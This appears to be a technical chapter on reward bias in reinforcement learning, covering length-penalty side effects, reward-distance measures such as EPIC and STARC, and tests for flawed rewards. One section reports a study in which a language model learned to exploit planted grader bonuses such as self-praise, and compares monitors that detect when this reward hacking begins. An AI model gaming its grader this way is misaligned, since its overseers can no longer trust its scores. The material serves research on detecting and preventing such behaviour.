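Most of these tests scored existing answers. Training a language model on the corrected reward is a harder test, because training pushes the model toward new ways to score well. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on the scores of one of the recent reward models, minus a penalty for length. At the strongest setting, the penalty was 8 points for every additional 100 tokens.

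| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened answers, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that expressions of doubt take up tokens and reward models already give them lower scores, so a length penalty further encourages the model to drop them. They call this *reward bias substitution*.

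Confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, so this explanation may be incomplete. The penalty may also have removed reasoning the model needed to answer correctly. In either case, a designer who checked only length would have counted the penalty as a success. A designer who checked accuracy only on multiple-choice questions would also have missed the drop, because accuracy on those didn't change.

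Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a bias has been removed or replaced by another, even if the designer knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the same corrected reward can lead different starting models to behave differently, while the fixed answers and their scores stay the same. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a replacement.

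They then used two existing corrections to choose the best of many sampled answers. With Fein and colleagues' method, the chosen answers to general questions improved for four of the five reward models and got worse for the fifth. An earlier correction for length cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled the answers to all questions. But among answers to the same question, all four recent reward models now gave higher rewards to shorter ones, and in three of them the length bias was stronger than before the correction.

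The proof shows that substitution can go unnoticed, but not that it is common. The direct evidence from training comes from one small language model, one reward model and one kind of penalty. That evidence is still reason to consider a correction unproven if it has been tested only on existing answers.

### Planting biases in a grader

Some language models train on scores from another language model, which grades each answer against a written list of criteria called a *rubric*. This method uses neither demonstrations nor human comparisons. The grader may have unknown biases, which makes it hard to tell when the model being trained starts to exploit them.

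Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding their own biases to the reward. An ordinary grader scored each answer, and a second grader added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The researchers could then compare the total reward with the ordinary grade. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

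The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. Before training, it scored 42.8 on a health benchmark. Training with the ordinary grader raised the score to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Exploitation began anywhere between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. The researchers suggest that training on the real task then makes the feature more common, which gives the model more chances to discover the bonus. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and the model took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it on both tasks.

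The researchers also built an AI agent to find when the exploitation began, using the training logs. It had access to the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the ordinary grades or the planted bias. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with simpler monitors that examined each training step separately.

| Detector | Runs in which it found exploitation | Total error in steps |
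|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, better of two versions | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| Claude Code with four different models | 6 of 6 | 198 to 420 |
| Monitor of single steps | 3 of 6 | 217 in the 3 runs |
| The same monitor with access to scores | 3 of 6 | 300 in the 3 runs |

Most of the specialised agent's error, 82 steps, came from the run with the format bias. Exploitation grew slowly in that run, and its start could reasonably be placed anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the definition. The agent's answer of 383 falls within that range. The single-step monitors probably did worse because one answer that praises itself can look harmless, while the pattern is clearer when a detector compares answers from early and late in training.

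All six runs in this comparison contained exploitation, so the results don't measure false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, usually one that a person could spot by reading a few answers. Natural biases may be subtler and occur together. Because the agent compares early logs with later ones, its accuracy in dating the exploitation doesn't show how soon it would raise an alarm during training.

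## Testing a reward for bias before and during training

A designer can find many of the biases in the corridor with a few lines of arithmetic before training an agent, instead of waiting for the agent to exploit the reward. Others show up after one more set of training runs. The table lists the tests in the order a designer would run them.

| When | Test | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
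| Before training | Rank hand-made trajectories by return | The reward and a calculator |
| Before training | Find how much risk the reward accepts | A view on how much risk is acceptable |
| Before training | Measure agreement with a person's ranking | Recorded attempts and someone to rank them |
| Before training | Compare the reward with another one | A second reward and a sample of steps |
| During training | Replace the learned reward with a constant | One more set of runs |
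| During training | Compare episode lengths with the demonstrations | The training logs |
| During training | Fix the episode length | Control over when episodes end |
| During training | Score the agent with an outside measure | A measure that played no part in the reward |
| After training | Probe the discriminator | The trained discriminator |
| After training | Retrain on the reward in a changed environment | A second environment and more runs |

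### Ranking a few trajectories by hand

The designer writes down a few trajectories whose correct ranking is obvious and calculates the return of each. A good starting set is a success, a success with one needless loop, an endless stall and an early exit. The table shows their returns in the corridor with γ = 0.99, under the task reward and two flawed rewards from earlier. One flawed reward subtracts 0.2 at every step, and the other adds 0.1 for every step that ends in cell 10 or 11.

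| Behaviour | Task reward | With the step penalty | With the bonus near the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.91 | −1.00 | 1.10 |
| Step back once from cell 11, then finish | 0.90 | −1.38 | 1.26 |
| Pace between cells 10 and 11 for ever | 0 | below −19 | 9.32 |
| Walk into the pit | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |

Success should have the highest return in every column, but the pit has the highest return with the step penalty, and the stall does with the bonus. The second row is the most useful for finding loops, because if one needless step back raises the return from 1.10 to 1.26, more of them will probably raise it further.

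*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends the same comparison for behaviour that a trained agent has already shown. The designer changes the bad trajectory as little as possible to remove the fault, then checks which version has the higher return.

They also ranked trajectories under published rewards. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the returns of a drive in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the drive that crashed a higher return.

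A reader often couldn't repeat this check from the publications alone. Only one of the ten gave the full reward, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step. At least 13 of the 19 also rewarded habits such as keeping to the middle of the lane. The researchers studied eight of these in detail, and none separated the shaping terms from the task reward.

A discriminator's reward doesn't exist before training, but the designer can test the formula with plausible values of D, such as 0.5 and 0.1 for ordinary steps. The test covers only behaviours that somebody thought of, so a reward that passes may still have a loophole.

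### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank success, waiting and failure correctly and still make a reckless gamble worthwhile. The *indifference point* is the chance of success at which taking the gamble and refusing it have the same expected return. If p is that chance,

G(refuse) = p × G(succeed) + (1 − p) × G(fail)

Suppose a driving reward gives 1 for a completed trip, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If each trip is completed with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when p − 10(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 10/11. Driving has the higher expected reward as long as fewer than 1 in 11 trips (about 9.1%) end in a crash.

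Knox and colleagues convert this figure into a distance per crash. At the indifference point, the car completes ten trips for every crash, and each crash happens halfway through another trip, so the car covers 10.5 trip lengths per crash. With ten-kilometre trips, that is one crash every 105 kilometres. For the indifference point to be one crash every million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 100,000 times the reward for a trip.

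Under even the most cautious of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. Real-world standards apply to all but one of the nine, which came from a racing game.

With a heavy penalty, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually until it reaches its true value. Behavioural cloning can supply the starting policy from demonstrations.

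These calculations leave out discounting, which Knox and colleagues treat as part of the learning method, not the task. Discounting can greatly change the agent's behaviour. If a trip takes 1,000 steps, a crash comes at step 500, and γ is 0.99, the crash is discounted much less than the arrival, so the agent accepts a crash rate of only 0.07%, compared with 9.1% without discounting. A designer should therefore calculate the rate both without discounting, to check the reward itself, and with it, to see what the agent will pursue.

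In the corridor, the task reward gives 0 both for pacing and for falling into the pit, so any chance of reaching the goal justifies any risk of falling in. If a fall would damage a real robot, the designer has to include that damage in the task reward.

### Agreement with a person's ranking

With more than a few trajectories, it helps to have one number for how well the reward's ranking matches a person's. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, the score that helped people tune the Lunar Lander weights. Without ties, it is

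(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

so it runs from −1 to 1. In their example, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, and a sensible person would do the reverse. The other five pairs agree, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

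The score counts every disagreement equally, whether it could kill somebody or may not matter at all. If the corridor's step penalty were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the reward would rank walking to the goal first, but it would still rank falling into the pit above endless pacing. Someone who would rather see the agent pace than fall would agree with the reward on two of the three pairs, and the score would be only 0.33. The designer should look at which pairs disagree as well as the score.

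To see whether the score helps people, the researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty, the grid world with food and water. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the score, and 95% when they saw both the score and a plot of the two rankings. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own scoring rule, so the study shows the score is useful when the ranking is right, but a real expert could be inconsistent or mistaken.

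Ranking needn't take long. In this small world, scores from 12 trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200. But the 12 have to include different kinds of behavior, because successful demonstrations alone wouldn't show how much reward the agent gets for stalling or leaving early.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) has a language model write many candidate rewards for a racing game, then uses the score to train agents only on those that agree best with stored preferences. These preferences come from a vision-language model that compares earlier agents, so its mistakes could affect which rewards are chosen. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the score to compare learned rewards with the true ones. Its method had the best score on two of three simulated robots, but scored 0.60 on the third, where an older method scored 0.88.

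Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models on a smooth version of the score. It averages tanh(α × difference in return) over the ranked pairs, with a minus sign for pairs in the wrong order. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, one mislabelled pair has only a limited effect on the average. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, the resulting rewards did as well as or better than those trained with the usual objective. A high score on the pairs used for training doesn't show that the reward is sound, so the designer has to hold out some rankings to test it.

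*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes asking people about invented trajectories instead of ranking recordings. Suppose the corridor's reward has one weight for success and another for each step. A designer might ask whether success would be worth 40 extra steps. If the answer is yes, the next question might be about 80 steps, and if no, about 20. With more weights, each question rules out roughly half of the remaining combinations, so the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

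The method skips any question whose answer follows from earlier ones, so the answers can't conflict. As a result, a careless answer permanently rules out the right weights, and nothing later reveals the mistake. The paper presents the method and its theory but doesn't test it on people.

### Comparing two rewards without training

A designer sometimes has a second reward to compare with, such as a trusted hand-written one or one learned from different recordings. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between rewards that is computed in two stages and ignores differences due to shaping.

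The program first strips out any potential-based shaping. For a step from s to s′, it calculates

adjusted reward = R(s, a, s′) + γ × M(s′) − M(s) − γ × M

where M(s) is the average reward for leaving s, over random actions and random next states, and M is the average over all starting states too. A high potential at s lowers the reward of every step out of s by the same amount, so subtracting M(s) cancels it. The M(s′) term does the same for the next state.

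For example, suppose a reward consists only of shaping, with potentials of 0 in state A and 1 in state B, and γ = 0.99. The step from A to B has a reward of 0.99. The average reward is −0.505 for steps that start in B, 0.495 for steps that start in A, and −0.005 over all steps. The adjusted reward for the step from A to B is 0.99 − 0.500 − 0.495 + 0.005 = 0, as it should be for a reward that doesn't favour any behaviour.

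The program then calculates the correlation c between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance of √((1 − c) / 2). The distance is 0 if the rewards are equivalent, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return an agent loses by optimising one instead of the other. The limit is loose, since it includes a factor of 16 / (1 − γ), or 1,600 at γ = 0.99. But the distance can reveal differences that would not show up in training. In one of their grids, two rewards with an EPIC distance of 0.27 lead to the same path if the agent always moves as intended. If it sometimes slips, one of them makes it take a longer route to stay away from a cliff.

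EPIC has a serious weakness in detecting reward bias, because adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the EPIC distance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists such shifts among the changes that preserve the best policy, which is true for tasks that never end. In the corridor, the EPIC distance between the task reward and the same reward plus 1 per step is zero, but an agent trained on the first walks to the goal, while one trained on the second paces forever.

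Adding the absorbing state to the sample, with its own reward of zero, fixes this. The extra 1 then applies to only some steps, so it no longer cancels.

The measured distance between two rewards also depends on which steps are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze, called Mirage, that matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's steps, but 0.40 when measured on a mixture of expert and random steps, and agents trained on Mirage did very badly. A designer who compares rewards only on the demonstrations would therefore not notice if one of them rewarded looping or stalling away from the demonstrated path.

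### Impossible steps and stronger guarantees

EPIC's averages include transitions between any two states, even if no action could produce them. This makes the distance valid whatever effects the actions have. But a learned reward was never trained on these impossible transitions, so its values for them are close to arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, compared two rewards for a simulated robot arm, one learned from labels and the other from preferences. EPIC placed the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182. Yet agents trained on it scored 32.8, while agents trained on the label-based reward scored 82.3, as high as those trained on the true reward.

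Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to average over nearly possible steps. It ranked the two rewards correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050. DARD needs an accurate model and works poorly when all the steps available from a state have almost the same reward. This is common for robots with short time steps and a smooth reward, such as the distance to a target.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version works as follows:

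1. Choose any fixed policy, such as random actions, and estimate its value V(s) from each state under the reward.
2. Replace the reward for each state and action with the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over the next states that the action really leads to.
3. Divide the result by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
4. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues also proved that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, relative to the range of returns available. If the distance is small, optimising the wrong reward can't lose much return, and if it is large, there are two policies for which using the wrong reward to choose between them loses a lot. They showed that EPIC gives neither guarantee in this form. Their proofs assume a finite number of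 states and actions.

Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the matching version of STARC, a modest improvement. Estimates are rougher in continuous environments. For a robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, though it should have been zero. The estimated distance between the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.71, so the estimates were still useful for ranking.

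STARC distances also depend on the environment. In the slippery version of cell 11, a reward for reaching the goal and a reward for each attempt have a distance of zero, because they rank all policies the same way there. If the floor there gets more slippery and the agent can also choose a dry approach, the two rewards rank the approaches differently, so the distance is positive. The designer should measure the distance in the environment where the agent will work, and include the absorbing state, as with EPIC.

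Outside benchmarks, a true reward is rarely available for comparison. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods, since a reward that several methods agree on is more likely to be right. That reasoning fails if the methods share a bias, for example because they all use the same reward formula.

### A constant reward and a fixed length

When a discriminator supplies the reward, the most informative test during training is to fix its output, D, at 0.5 and leave everything else unchanged. If the score stays close to that of the real run, the agent in the real run learned little from the demonstrations. This happened with the Hopper robot, which reached a third of the expert's score with D fixed.

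The AIRL formula gives zero at D = 0.5, so the test can't reveal the negative rewards the formula gives early in training. A second run with D fixed at 0.1 includes them, since every step then has a reward of −2.20.

The designer can combine this test with episodes of fixed length. The table shows what the score reflects in each of the four cases.

| Reward | Episodes can end early | All episodes have the same length |
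|---|---|---|
| Constant | Chance and the ending rule | Chance alone |
| Learned | Chance, the ending rule and the demonstrations | Chance and the demonstrations |

A large gap within the top row means the agent learns much of the task from the ending rule, while a small gap within the right-hand column means it learns little from the demonstrations. The imitation library's developers list this kind of comparison as an acceptable exception to their rule against variable-length episodes.

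The score can drop when episodes have a fixed length even if the reward is unbiased, because ending episodes early also makes training more efficient. The designer should give the fixed-length runs more training before concluding that the reward is biased.

### Episode lengths and outside measures

One easy test is to compare the agent's episode lengths with those of the demonstrations. In the corridor, where demonstrations take ten steps, an average of two suggests a termination bias, and runs that reach the time limit suggest a survival bias. The average alone can miss both biases, since an agent that walks into the pit in half its episodes and paces for eight steps before walking to the goal in the other half also averages ten. Plotting lengths separately for each kind of ending is therefore better.

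*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) reports episode lengths for Klask, a table game in which two players steer magnetic pegs and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. Demonstrations from a trained program averaged about 144 steps. Episodes between two copies of a GAIL agent averaged 104 steps, and 20% of them ended with a peg in a goal, which is a mistake. With behavioural cloning, episodes averaged 147 steps and 16% ended this way. Short episodes are a warning here, but they don't show whether the reward encouraged mistakes or the agent played badly.

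The recordings also have to be comparable to the agent's episodes. The human games in the same dataset averaged about 727 steps, but the simulator stops every episode at 250, so no agent could match that length, whatever its reward.

The designer also needs a measure of success that isn't used in the reward, such as goals scored or parts assembled. The discriminator's statistics can't replace it. In the Klask experiment, the discriminator's accuracy was 55% to 60% and its loss was 0.68, close to the 50% and 0.69 expected under perfect imitation. Yet the agent mostly drifted passively towards the centre of the board.

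Logging both the outside measure and the training reward helps locate a fault. If the reward rises and success doesn't, the reward is probably wrong. If neither rises, the fault may be in the learning algorithm. These results are harder to interpret when the reward comes from a discriminator, because the reward keeps changing as the agent improves.

An outside measure can mislead too. The Klask agent scored 1.14 goals for each one it conceded, but it was playing a copy of itself, so the ratio should be near 1 however well it plays. In a separate experiment, starting from demonstrations seemed to harm an agent with a detailed reward in a single training run. The effect disappeared when Sohm and colleagues used five runs and a different opponent. A designer can test whether a measure would detect a bias by deliberately planting one, as researchers did with rubric graders.

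### Probing the discriminator

After training, the designer can test which features the discriminator uses. The usual method is to change one feature of recorded steps while holding the rest fixed, then score each version again.

Sohm and colleagues did this with the distance between the peg and the ball. The discriminator's logit fell steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of −1. The discriminator had learned to associate good play with staying near the ball, which was also a hand-written term in the expert program's reward. But over the whole range of distances, the logit fell only from 0.09 to 0, so D stayed between 0.50 and 0.52.

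That signal is weak. Under −log(1 − D), a step right next to the ball would earn 0.74 and a step far away 0.69. Over 100 steps, an agent would gain about 4.6 more by staying close than by staying far away, and it could gain as much by making the episode seven steps longer. A probe that reports only the order of the scores would miss this, so the designer should compare the size of the effect with the reward for an ordinary step.

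Something other than the weak signal may have ruined the agent's play. The expert program's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL agent used its maximum of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues note that the discriminator might have told the two apart by speed alone. That would have made it almost perfectly accurate, yet its accuracy was low, possibly because its training paused whenever it became too accurate. Varying the speed in the same way as the distance would help to settle the question.

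A designer should also test whether the discriminator's score changes with features that ought not to matter, such as the background of an image or the time since the episode began. If changing one of these features noticeably changes the score, the agent can earn reward without doing the task. But changing one feature at a time can create situations that never occur, and the discriminator's scores for those situations mean little.

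### Retraining in a changed environment

The last test is to train new agents from scratch on the learned reward, first in the original environment and then in a changed one. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. Gleave and colleagues point out that the agent will still go to A, so the error appears only when A is out of reach.

The test uses a maze where the agent has to get around a wall. The changed version moves the wall, so an agent that repeats its old route runs into it. The table shows average returns under the true reward, where higher is better.

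| Reward used for training | Agent trained alongside the reward | New agent, same maze | New agent, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, depends on the state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, depends on state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL rewards looked excellent in the first column of numbers because they guided the agents that trained alongside them, but they failed with new agents, even in the original maze. Sapora and colleagues found the same weakness in common deep imitation methods.

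The row for the true reward is an essential control because if new agents also fail with that reward, the changed environment may be too hard or the learning algorithm may be at fault. The scores in that row also show how noisy the test is. Agents trained on preferences beat those trained on the true reward by 1.5 points in the changed maze, so a gap of that size between two learned rewards would mean little.

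The change to the environment should target the bias the designer suspects. Moving a wall tests whether the reward depends on the old route. Moving the goal further away tests for termination bias, because a longer walk makes ending the episode early more attractive under negative rewards. Raising the time limit tests for survival bias, since an agent that gains by stalling will use the extra time.
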